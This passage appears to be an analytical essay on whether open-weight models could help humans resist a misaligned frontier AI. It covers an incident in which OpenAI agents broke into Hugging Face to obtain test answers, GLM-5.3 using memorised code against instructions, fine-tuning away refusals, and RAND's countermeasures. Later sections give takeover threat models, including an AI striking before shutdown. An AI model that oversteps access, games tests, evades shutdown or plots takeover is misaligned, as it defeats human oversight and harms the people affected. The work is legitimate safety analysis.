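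The title of AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) overstates GLM-5.2's part. People stopped the intrusion by cutting off access, and GLM-5.2 helped them work out what had happened.

### Advantages that defenders might not have again

GLM-5.2 was weaker than the agents it was investigating. American government testers had judged it about equal to GPT-5.2, which is several versions older than GPT-5.6 Sol. It was still useful because following a clever attack step by step can be much easier than inventing one, and the agents could not change the logged actions in response to the investigation.

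Because Hugging Face ran the model locally, no outside company could block the work, and Hugging Face didn't have to send the attack records, or the credentials in them, to anyone else. Running a model locally would also help in the foreclosure scenario, where the misaligned system might control the companies that host commercial models and could read whatever defenders sent them.

Hugging Face owns suitable servers, but a smaller group could probably do the same analysis more slowly. If the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 100 for each action, then at the speeds owners have measured on clusters of four DGX Sparks, reading would take about 19 hours and writing about 18, or a day and a half in total. Nobody seems to have tested whether the much smaller Qwen 3.6 27B could analyze the same logs well enough.

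The agents also made the defenders' work easier than a hostile system would. They were trying to get the answers to a test, and lasting control of Hugging Face would not have helped with that. Most of their actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the technical timeline, told Forlini that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used a mode that only simulates the result.

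The agents also left good records. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it reconstructed their actions from their own logs on an outside machine they had used. A system that expected an investigation could have deleted or falsified those logs.

The agents left confusing evidence even without trying to mislead anyone. Rob T. Lee, who helped write an industry post-mortem of the incident, describes the problem in an article for SANS, a cybersecurity training institute. The logs contained long passages of the agents talking to themselves, and test code was scattered across the systems. Staff could not tell this code from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. They rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies instead of trying to work out which parts were safe.

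That rebuilding depended on clean copies, working suppliers and a functioning network. Hugging Face also had help from outside forensic specialists and could report the attack to the police. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists three things that worked, only the last of which came from a language model: replacing credentials on a large scale, using infrastructure that staff can replace rather than repair, and reconstructing the timeline with AI.

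The log analysis did not identify who was responsible. Hugging Face said in its first disclosure that it did not know which model was behind the attack. Its logs contained the name of an OpenAI server, but the two companies made the connection only after they compared notes. RAND's report *Infinite Potential* also found that attribution was a key need, based on an exercise in which participants acted as senior American officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. If a misaligned system had taken over its developer, investigators could not count on the developer to call them and explain, or to switch the model off.

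### When the opponent's ability matters

The Hugging Face investigation was close to a fixed-difficulty task. Keeping the agents out in the first place was an adversarial task, and Hugging Face failed at it. In CAISI's formula for test results, a model's chance of success depends only on its own ability and the difficulty of the task. For a contest between two sides, we can replace the difficulty with the ability of the opponent:

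chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(opponent's ability − own ability))

On CAISI's scale, as in chess ratings, a 400-point difference multiplies the odds by ten. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of repairing a control program and a 50% chance of winning a contest against an equal opponent. If the opponent improves by 400 points, the model still has a 90% chance of repairing the program, but its chance of winning falls to 9%. After another 400 points it falls to 1%. This example leaves out some advantages of real defenders, such as knowing their own network, which would be worth some extra points.

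Few countermeasures are purely one type. A fixed-difficulty task becomes adversarial if the opponent can tamper with the information it depends on or respond before people finish the task.

| Countermeasure | Type of task | How the opponent could make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Mostly fixed | Alter the documents |
| Logistics | Mostly fixed | Falsify stock records or disrupt deliveries |
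| Medical research | Mostly fixed | Corrupt data or close laboratories |
| Log analysis | Mixed | Delete or forge records |
| Software repair | Mixed | Find and use flaws before people fix them |
| Coordination | Mixed | Listen in or impersonate people |
| Detection of deception | Adversarial | Learn what the detector misses |
| Active cyber defense | Adversarial | Adapt to each move |

### Help with mostly fixed tasks

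Translation and logistics are probably the safest uses for a surviving model. An engineer can often tell whether a translated generator manual makes sense by looking at the generator. A model could also write a program that plans fuel deliveries to hospitals, and people can check that the plan does not overfill a truck or leave out a hospital. Falsified figures for the fuel left at each depot would be harder to detect, so someone might have to go and look.

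We have less direct evidence that the assistants could help with medical research. GLM-5.2 does well on hard science questions, but answering questions is only part of research. Even after OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology, it was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

A model also cannot shorten the experiments themselves. If reading and planning take up 30% of a project's time and a model makes them ten times faster, the project still takes 73% as long. Medical research would therefore help mainly in a struggle that lasted for years, but a doctor who needed advice on a known disease could use a model's help at once.

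### Logs, software and coordination

People can keep the difficulty of log analysis nearly fixed by protecting the logs before an attack. A machine can send a copy of each entry to a second machine that accepts new entries but can't erase old ones. An intruder could then add misleading entries but not remove the true ones. Investigators would have to find the real actions in a lot of noise, which is tedious for people but suits a model that can read the whole log.

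Open-weight models have a good record in software repair with some scaffolds, as AISLE's experiments with known flaws showed. But memorisation can help a model succeed, as the company Irregular found when it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on open-source programs in which it had planted flaws. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model had probably seen the original programs in training, which helped it spot what had changed.

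This kind of memory helps someone check whether an intruder has altered a well-known program. It would not help with a power station's private control software, so Irregular's result is a reason to expect the assistants to perform worse there than test scores suggest.

When the opponent is looking for the same flaws, defenders also have to fix them before it finds them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and defenders fix 90. If the opponent has an independent 50% chance of finding each of the remaining ten, it has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one. But a properly fixed flaw stays fixed however capable the opponent becomes, so repairs made before the crisis remain useful. People also have to install each repair on the affected machines, possibly without the usual update services.

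Surviving models could also help people coordinate by summarising reports from many towns, translating between rescue teams, and turning a general plan into instructions for each site. The frontier system could eavesdrop on these messages or send convincing false ones. Groups that had exchanged cryptographic keys in person beforehand could check who sent a message, almost regardless of how capable their models were, but this would be much harder for groups that first made contact during the crisis.

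### Detecting deception

A weak model is a poor judge of a stronger one's honesty. The small model that Suvarna and colleagues tested approved almost all of its own failed attempts at one task, even though nobody was trying to fool it. A frontier system could also practise fooling the weak model on its own copy.

In one set of Irregular's tests, the testers told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Someone who checked only the answers would have thought the model was doing well. According to Help Net Security, Irregular advises monitoring a model's reasoning and actions as well as its results. People could do this with their own assistants because they would have complete records of what those assistants wrote, whereas they would usually see only what the frontier system disclosed.

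Defenders can also use deception. In the SANS article, Lee recommends scattering fake passwords, accounts and machines around a network, because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. No honest user has a reason to use a fake password, so anyone who tries one is very probably an intruder. If 10% of the passwords on a system are fake and an intruder tries 20 at random, it has an 88% chance of using at least one fake. A local model could generate many realistic decoys. A more capable intruder would probably be better at recognising them, and could try only passwords it had seen someone use.

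### Active cyber defense

Active cyber defense means driving an intruder out of a network or pursuing the intruder on other machines, and it needs many of the same skills as attacking. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each of which required it to plan several dependent steps and recover from failed ones. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun to show similar progress with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

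Completing three scenarios at least once is much easier than completing them reliably against a stronger opponent that fights back. GLM-5.3's tendency to break rules is also more serious in this kind of work. A defender might tell an assistant to disconnect all infected computers except the hospital's, and an assistant that ignored the exception could do more damage than the intruder. Irregular advises organisations to test how well a model keeps to such restrictions before giving it more freedom.

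For these reasons, people might use surviving models to propose moves and have a person approve each one. That would be slower, and speed matters. The agents in the Hugging Face attack made 7,677 recorded actions in one day, more than five a minute on average. As a compromise, people could let the models take a few harmless, reversible actions on their own, such as disconnecting one computer from the network.

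### RAND's study of last resorts

If a misaligned system had already spread around the world, governments might consider far more drastic measures. Vermeer (2025) examined three of them in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. He chose options that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He assumed an AI so dangerous that very heavy collateral damage could be acceptable.

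The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, each of which would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that the strongest part of each pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody can be sure how much equipment would break. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the pulse's field strength tenfold, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded.

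The United States would need enough suitable weapons and missiles to deliver them. It would also need to convince other nuclear powers that it was not attacking them. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all the necessary conditions could be met.

Such an attack could be disastrous for people who relied on open-weight models, because it might destroy home computers and the power grid while sparing the frontier system in a shielded data centre. Disconnected machines stored inside metal cabinets would have a better chance of surviving, but their owners would still need electricity.

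Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, though Vermeer still expects massive economic harm. He considers three ways to do it:

- **Stop the routing system**, which finds paths for data between networks. The government would need control of most of the companies that run the internet's backbone, many of them outside the United States.
- **Stop the domain name system**, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate its central servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could store the numerical addresses and carry on.
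- **Disconnect cables and exchange points.** Disabling 10 to 20 of the largest exchange points and some important groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. A full disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and private links and satellites would still carry some data.

Vermeer considers the first two technically possible but doubts they would stop a very capable AI from communicating. He thinks reliable physical disconnection would require rebuilding parts of the internet in advance. All three methods would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from individual machines without using the internet to organise the work.

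Locally stored models would be especially useful at that point, because most people couldn't reach hosted ones. An engineer with GLM-5.2 on a workstation could still ask how to inspect a server or set up a radio link. People would also need printed or locally stored manuals, and plans for what each site should do, because new ones would be hard to send out.

The third option is to use AI tools against the rogue AI, and Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power to keep it from the rogue AI. They would need to break into computers and change themselves faster than the rogue AI could remove them. Ideally they would also have a switch to turn them off afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

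A "hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would need to break into machines and defeat an adaptable opponent while staying under human control. Vermeer suspects that keeping it under control may conflict with defeating the opponent, because an AI with tight limits on its actions could lose to one with none.

Vermeer considers AI tools highly speculative but relatively more likely to work than the other options, partly because a rogue AI might have to gather computing power from hacked machines, while the government could use whole data centres to run the AI hunting it. In the foreclosure scenario, the misaligned system would have the advantage because it would control most of the chips. Vermeer also assumes that humans would have a tool able to break into systems because the rogue AI would already have that skill, but this does not follow if the rogue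 AI is the only system that has it. Today's open-weight models look unsuited to hunting a rogue AI, since Kimi K3 rarely finished AISI's long simulated attack even without defenders.

The vermin might need less skill than the hunter, because they would only have to waste computing power. But they would waste it on every machine they infected, including the machines people used to run their own assistants.

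Vermeer left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, but says they would probably work better where people can identify specific targets. A system that had cornered the chips might keep most of its computing power in a few hundred large buildings. Surviving models could help people decide which power lines to cut and how to keep nearby hospitals running, which is mostly a fixed-difficulty task. People would still have to reach the switches and keep control of them.

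Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that governments should prepare together before a crisis so that they can respond locally and quickly. Such preparation would suit surviving open-weight models better than a last-minute attempt to turn them into weapons.

### Refusals and their removal

Developers of hosted models block dangerous requests in two ways. They train the model to decline them, and they run separate filters on their servers that can block a request or an answer. A person who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't have to use the developer's filters. Fine-tuning can also remove the trained refusals, as OpenAI's researchers showed with gpt-oss. Some models comply even without fine-tuning. The official release of GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios in Irregular's tests.

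This helped Hugging Face because an investigator and an attacker can send a model the same text. Suppose a hosted model receives 10,000 requests containing real attack commands from defenders and 100 from criminals. A filter that blocks them all delays 100 defensive requests for every criminal request it stops. That may be sensible in normal times, if one successful attack does more harm than 100 delays. In an emergency the delays could be far more harmful, but defenders cannot change the filter on someone else's server.

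Developers could make exceptions to their safeguards for verified defenders. That would help with everyday incidents, but verification takes time and depends on the developer. Lee argues that "an exception process is not a fallback". Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing a local model before an incident. It also says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

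The same freedom helps attackers. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said in Helsinki that an open model was useful to his company because staff could adapt and run it themselves, and according to ETN he acknowledged that attackers can use the same properties. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quotes Mazin Gilbert, who runs the Agentic AI Foundation, as replying that both open and closed models have vulnerabilities and that people can fix the ones they can see. Gilbert was talking about flaws in the models themselves, so his reply doesn't answer the worry that criminals will use a model without refusals to attack other people.

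The danger depends on who the attacker is. A criminal with little skill could gain a great deal from GLM-5.3, and people face that risk whether or not a misaligned system ever appears. A frontier system that can already hack better than any open-weight model would gain much less from having one. In the foreclosure scenario, the ability to remove a model's refusals therefore helps humans more than it helps the misaligned system, although criminals could take advantage of the disorder.

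Defenders who remove a model's refusals still need it to obey restrictions. It has to read malicious code when they ask and stay off the machines they tell it to leave alone. GLM-5.3 was willing to do the offensive work but did not reliably obey restrictions, and fine-tuning a model to accept any request could make it worse at obeying them. People who prepare a model for emergencies would have to test both its willingness and its obedience, using the version they plan to use in an emergency.

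## Whether weaker assistants would be enough against a stronger system

People could use surviving models well for every task described so far and still lose. The outcome would also depend on how large a lead defenders can tolerate, how many chips each side has, and how the stronger system reacts to having rivals. Nobody can test this in advance, so the evidence is mostly arguments about imagined scenarios.

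### The case for defences in many hands

*My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik Buterin, 2025) makes the most detailed optimistic case. In the scenario it answers, a superintelligence releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray once almost everyone is infected, and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin objects that the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters, ultraviolet lamps and virus sensors by then.

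He gives rough figures for how such defences would combine. Cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people at once that they are infected by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut the spread by a factor of 18. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, they would now infect about 0.83, and the outbreak would die out after about six cases for every person infected at the start. But these defences mainly limit the spread between people. A system with enough drones could infect 100 million people directly, and about 600 million would catch the disease.

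Buterin accepts that such a war would be extremely dangerous even with good defences. He hopes that a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. He is also optimistic about computer security in the long run. An attacker will find many flaws if it alone has a superhuman tool for finding them, but once everyone has such a tool, developers can find the flaws before they release their software.

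His argument holds only if the leading AI does not control all the local authorities that run physical security, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and does not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to resist.

Buterin's argument would apply to surviving open-weight models only for a while. He says defence is unrealistic where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else at least somewhat keeps up, which is the situation foreclosure is meant to create. Models saved before the crisis would fall further behind as the frontier advanced. The argument therefore supports spreading AI and installing defences beforehand more than it supports relying on old models afterwards. For example, an air filter fitted in 2026 works just as well when the opponent's AI improves.

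### How large a lead is too large

Kokotajlo agreed that a rival company with friendly AI could defeat any particular plan, such as a biological attack, by preparing carefully. But he thought a six-month lead would probably be too large during very fast progress, because the stronger AI might find a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Tom Davidson replied that six months seemed fine, since building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years.

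Most estimates put the lag of open-weight models at four to eight months, and even the lowest is longer than the three months that would make Kokotajlo more hopeful. The same lag would also mean a larger gap in capability if AI development sped up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for how governments should handle advanced AI, that a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into one year. At that pace, a six-month lag would equal five years of ordinary progress. Davidson's point still partly holds, because faster research would not make concrete set or ships sail ten times faster. It is weaker if the misaligned system can win by hacking machines that already exist.

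Surviving an attack is also easier than winning a war. Kokotajlo gives the example of France, which might have a power grid that a superintelligence couldn't hack but still lose to a huge robot army built in the United States and China. Finnveden suggests having different AI systems run different military units, so that no single system controls them all, but he worries that the systems might all be misaligned and work together.

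Buterin prefers defences that make people harder to hurt over ones that hunt down attackers, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central security system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo replied that this isn't always possible, and that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armour. He thinks the best strategy for superintelligence is to make sure the most powerful AI at any time is aligned. That strategy doesn't help in the foreclosure scenario, which begins when the most powerful AI is already misaligned.

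The commenter abramdemski raised the problem that AI would have to invent most of the defences. If the best AIs all belonged to one hostile coalition, they could fail to invent the crucial ones or supply poor versions. Surviving open-weight models would help a little, because people could ask a model outside the coalition to check a design or propose another. But that model would have to be capable enough to notice a fault that a superintelligence had hidden.

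A defence that works helps only if someone deploys it. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's article, asked people with similar hopes why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. Buterin concedes that some of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world, but he argues that a world with superintelligence could deploy them much faster. People with only old models and shrinking supplies would be in a situation more like today's.

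Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that even powerful friendly AI would be enough. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work a person can.) Byrnes argues that in many scenarios friendly AGIs would fail because attacking is easier than defending, humans would not trust them enough to let them act, and they would be short of resources. Better cybersecurity and global coordination seem unlikely to solve this. The only feasible options may be extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that humans can't correct or switch off.

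All three of Byrnes's difficulties would be worse for surviving open-weight models. The models would be weaker than the AI they faced, people would have good reasons to restrict them, and the opponent would hold most of the chips. But Byrnes's argument is about protecting the whole world, and a town that only wanted to keep its clinic running could need much less.

Controlled or aligned AI could plausibly defend people against misaligned AI and compete with it for resources, so having some may be better than having none. The benefit is greatest when the safer AI is also the more powerful. A balance of power between companies or countries does not protect people if most of the AI cooperates against humans. Enough of the AI and enough of the hardware must be working for people.

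### Copying the stronger side's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) presents an argument, credited to Jessica Taylor, about how much influence people could keep. Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. If the humans divide into 99 equal groups, each group starts with the same resources as the AI. Because of this symmetry, a group that uses its resources equally well should not fall behind the AI, so humans together would keep 99% of the influence.

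The symmetry depends on people being able to copy whatever the misaligned AI does. If it grows rich by trading shares, an aligned AI could make the same trades for its owners. Christiano calls this strategy-stealing. The influence people gain this way must also be flexible, meaning they can decide later what to use it for.

In the foreclosure scenario, humans would start with a much smaller share. If the misaligned system took the five largest owners' chips and people kept the rest, they would have about 29% of the world's computing power. If they kept only 1% of the rest, they would have about 0.4%. People would also have land, factories and their own labour, so computing power is only a rough measure of their position. But if influence were proportional to computing power, even the smaller share might be very valuable, provided people could keep it.

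Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and considers alignment the most important. If people can build smart AI but can't make it work for them, they can't use it to gain influence. The assumption could also fail if abilities are unequal. Someone with GLM-5.2 can't copy a strategy that requires superhuman hacking, even if they know what the opponent is doing. Wei Dai added in a comment on the post that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it.

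Humans are also easier to threaten. A system that doesn't care whether people live can threaten to release a plague or destroy the ecosystems people need, and people can't make the same threat in return. Christiano notes that a machine has weaknesses too, since it depends on complicated infrastructure. In this scenario, though, the misaligned system would control much of that infrastructure.

People also have to use much of what they have to stay alive and look after each other. In Christiano's example, an AI with 1% of the resources devotes all of them to gaining long-term influence, while humans devote only a tenth of theirs. The AI might then end up with about 10% of the influence. By the same arithmetic, if humans began with 29% of the computing power and devoted a tenth of it to the contest, while the AI devoted all of its own, humans would supply about 4% of the total effort.

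Christiano concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation for thinking about alignment. He also notes that a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful without copying it. If the misaligned system held most of the resources, it would have that advantage over humans. For people with weaker models, a proportional share is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

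### Chips when anyone can have the weights

If both sides have the same weights, the one with more chips can run more copies. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on "the capability of AI systems and the number of AI chips" available to run them. They also call computing power a core determinant of capability, citing a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its benchmark results. Some readers of the paper draw a narrower conclusion, that computing power for inference is the only lasting advantage once weights spread.

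A side with more chips can train better models and run more of them. Open weights remove only part of this advantage, by letting people skip the original training run.

The misaligned system could also use the same public weights. It could save compute by running GLM-5.2 on captured chips for the jobs that model could handle, and keep its own model for harder work. People would have to use public models for the harder work too.

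Under favourable conditions, small models could still let people run more assistants than there are copies of the frontier system. Suppose one frontier copy needs as much computing power as ten assistants. With 29% of the world's computing power, people could run about four assistants for every frontier copy. With 0.4%, they could run only one for every 24 copies. Even in the first case, if numbers mattered most, the frontier system could run small assistants too, and more of them than people could.

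Humans would have a clearer advantage in numbers if they discovered the misaligned system before it controlled many chips. It might then have to hide on stolen machines while people ran assistants in whole data centres. Surviving open-weight models would therefore be more useful for stopping the system from cornering the chips than for winning them back.

### When numbers make up for ability

Suppose a town's water system uses 30,000 pieces of software, and 300 of them each contain one flaw that would let an intruder in. Assistants search for the flaws so that engineers can fix them. The frontier system is better at finding flaws, and it needs only one. If a single attempt finds a flaw with probability w for an assistant and s for the frontier system, the number of assistant attempts that equals one frontier attempt is

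equivalent attempts = ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − w)

The table uses invented probabilities for three groups of flaws.

| Flaws | Assistant's chance per attempt | Frontier system's chance | Equivalent attempts | Left after 100 assistant attempts on each piece | Left after 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 easy | 20% | 50% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 hard | 2% | 20% | 11 | 12 | 0 |
| 10 beyond the assistants | 0% | 5% | No number is enough | 10 | 10 |

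For easy and hard flaws, having more assistants makes up for their being weaker. The assistants don't know which pieces have flaws, so they have to check all 30,000. If each attempt takes an hour, 500 attempts on every piece take 15 million hours. That would take 10,000 assistants about two months and 1,000 assistants about 20 months. If the attack is likely within the year, having ten times as many assistants could decide whether the hard flaws get fixed in time.

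After that, more assistants would not help, because even a million of them would leave the last ten flaws in place. If the frontier system made 20 attempts at each flaw, it would have a better than 99.99% chance of finding at least one. The earlier work would have protected the town only from less capable intruders.

A small improvement in ability can make it useful again to run many attempts. If fine-tuning gave the assistants even a 1% chance of finding each of the last ten flaws on each attempt, 500 attempts would leave only about a 6% chance that any flaw remained unfound. The difference between no chance and a small chance therefore matters a great deal, but people running ordinary tests may be unable to tell which the assistants have.

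The real situation would probably be worse than the example. Repeated attempts by the same model tend to miss the same flaws, engineers would have to sort real flaws from false alarms, and the opponent would not wait for the search to finish. But people might not have to find the last ten flaws. They could disconnect the control system from the network and send someone to turn the valves by hand. This would be less convenient for the town, but the opponent could no longer use its superior hacking to get in remotely.

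### How the misaligned system might respond

The existence of rivals could change what the misaligned system does, in ways that help or harm people. It might ignore weak rivals. In *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models ...*, an essay about the neglect of open models, Dickson (2025) asked why the leading AI in *AI 2027* never attacks the people who own such models. One of the scenario's authors replied that it would strike first at any rivals who seemed a real threat, but that most of these owners, and probably all, would not be a threat.

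A commenter called Viliam took a similar view of people hiding in bunkers. The superintelligence would have no need to care about them if they stayed hidden for decades, and they would reveal themselves if they tried to do anything important. Viliam was discussing survivors in general, but by extension this reasoning suggests that people could use open-weight models to translate manuals for years without provoking an attack, but might draw one if they started training a stronger model.

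The misaligned system might also wait. Buterin argues that good defences could deter it from attacking. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, expects a hostile AI to hide its intentions until it is confident of success. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he compares this to the attack on Pearl Harbor, but says a superintelligence would not misjudge its chances as Japan did.

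A delay may help people if new open-weight models keep coming out and people keep improving their defences, but if the system has quietly cut off the chip supply, its lead will probably grow while it waits. A patient system might therefore cut off the supply first and postpone any open attack. This argument follows from combining Buterin's and Alexander's views with the growing gap, though neither of them makes it.

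Some systems might not be able to wait for better odds. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI that expects its developer to shut it down or delete it could reasonably gamble on a small chance of takeover. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's similar point that a model due for replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance.

Stronger open-weight models could create the same pressure if the system expected them to make a later attack harder, though this too is an inference. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of success now and an 80% chance in a year. Waiting is better if the system has more than a 37.5% chance of remaining free to act until then. If future open-weight models and better defences would reduce the later chance of success to 40%, waiting would be better only if that chance of remaining free were above 75%. The system might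 therefore attack earlier if it expected strong rivals, but an early attack would also be more likely to fail than one it had years to prepare.

Models that people already have would make an attack by a misaligned system harder both now and later. If they reduced its chance of success by the same proportion at both times, they would not change the best time to attack.

The most worrying response would be a broader attack on hardware or people. Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries to sabotage each other's AI projects, by hacking or, if necessary, by bombing data centres, before any of them gains a monopoly. They were writing about governments, but a misaligned system could have a similar reason to destroy machines that might threaten its position.

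One of their safety proposals is that AI chips should need regular authorisation codes and stop working without them, which would make smuggled chips less useful. But a misaligned system that gained control of the codes could disable surviving chips without having to find them, a possibility the paper does not discuss. The danger would be greatest for new chips designed with this feature, which is another reason for people to keep some older machines that work offline.

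Viliam suggested that a superintelligence could list everyone who used air filters, then shoot them while a virus killed the rest. Nobody in that discussion applied the idea to people who own AI hardware, but a misaligned system could target them in the same way. If it couldn't find all the machines, it might have more reason to attack the whole population, in which case open weights would have harmed the people they were supposed to help.

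Today's open-weight models seem too weak to have much effect on these choices if the opponent is a superintelligence. They would be more useful against a frontier system only slightly ahead of them, but that system would also be more likely to attack them.

### The same weights in other hands

Other misaligned AI agents, criminals and terrorists could use open-weight models too. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed an open letter supporting open weights. Supporters argue that bad people will get such models anyway and that good people can use them for defence. Alexander and Dickson both see value in that argument and take the dangers seriously, but they disagree about how urgent the dangers are.

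Alexander is neutral about open weights and would not spend political effort on banning them now. He thinks the best closed models are about six months ahead of open ones. If those closed models are aligned, they can warn people about a dangerous open-weight model and help them prepare, and he thinks defenders will have the advantage even after that. He also expects governments to act quickly after a first small disaster, though they rarely act before one. Relying on such a warning would not work for a superintelligent takeover, because the AI would avoid giving one, so he thinks people should prepare for that in advance.

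On biological terrorism, Alexander assumes that the first AI-assisted attacks would be small. He points out that the median attack on Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-government groups killed no one. AI would make attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and he expects a ban after the first few deaths. He acknowledges that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody might try one between those two stages.

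As a rough calculation, suppose the effectiveness of attacks doubles every four months. About three years then pass between the first doubling and the tenth, when attacks become about a thousand times as effective. If serious attempts happen at random, the chance of none in that period is 22% at a rate of about one every two years, and 74% at one every ten years. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, which would make an early warning more likely.

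Dickson is much less willing to wait. Dickson's later essay, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026), argues that most of the defences companies propose for closed models fail for open ones, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can monitor what they do at home. Limited computing power would not stop every attacker either. An attacker who needs instructions and some help with laboratory mistakes could get both from a single copy, while defenders might need thousands of copies to protect everything the attacker could target.

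Kokotajlo told Dickson that an "army of superintelligences" working for governments would probably discover any terrorists who used an older open-weight model, and could limit the damage if it missed them. Dickson replies in the later essay that the danger from biological weapons has begun to appear before the army has. Worldwide surveillance would take a long time to organise, and might threaten the freedoms it was supposed to protect. Yet Dickson does not want to ban open models now, and considers them one of the few checks on the power of the companies and governments that control the strongest AI.

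Alexander and Kokotajlo's disagreement changes if the most capable system is misaligned. Alexander's six months of warning depend on a trustworthy closed AI being ahead, and Kokotajlo's army would be working for the misaligned system. People would then face both that system and criminals with open-weight models, with only similar open-weight models to help them.

Kokotajlo also told Dickson that a model a year behind would be irrelevant during very fast progress. When Dickson asked for evidence, Kokotajlo cited *AI 2027*'s own forecasts of how fast progress would be. If he is right, old open-weight models would do little harm in a world with well-controlled superintelligences and would be of little use against a misaligned one. If a year's lag matters less than he thinks, they would be more dangerous and more useful.

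A model can be more dangerous than useful, or the reverse, depending on the task. Hendrycks and colleagues argue for widely sharing technology that mainly helps defenders and restricting technology that could help an attacker cause a catastrophe. They would ban the release of models as capable as expert virologists. They think attackers have the advantage against power grids and water systems, whose operators can take years to install fixes, but that frequently updated software such as Chrome is easier to defend.

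Someone preparing a reserve of models for emergencies could follow the same principle and choose ones that are good at repairing software and translating manuals but know little about making pathogens. Separating these abilities might be hard, since fine-tuning and a web browser seemed to make up for much of the missing biology data in OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment.
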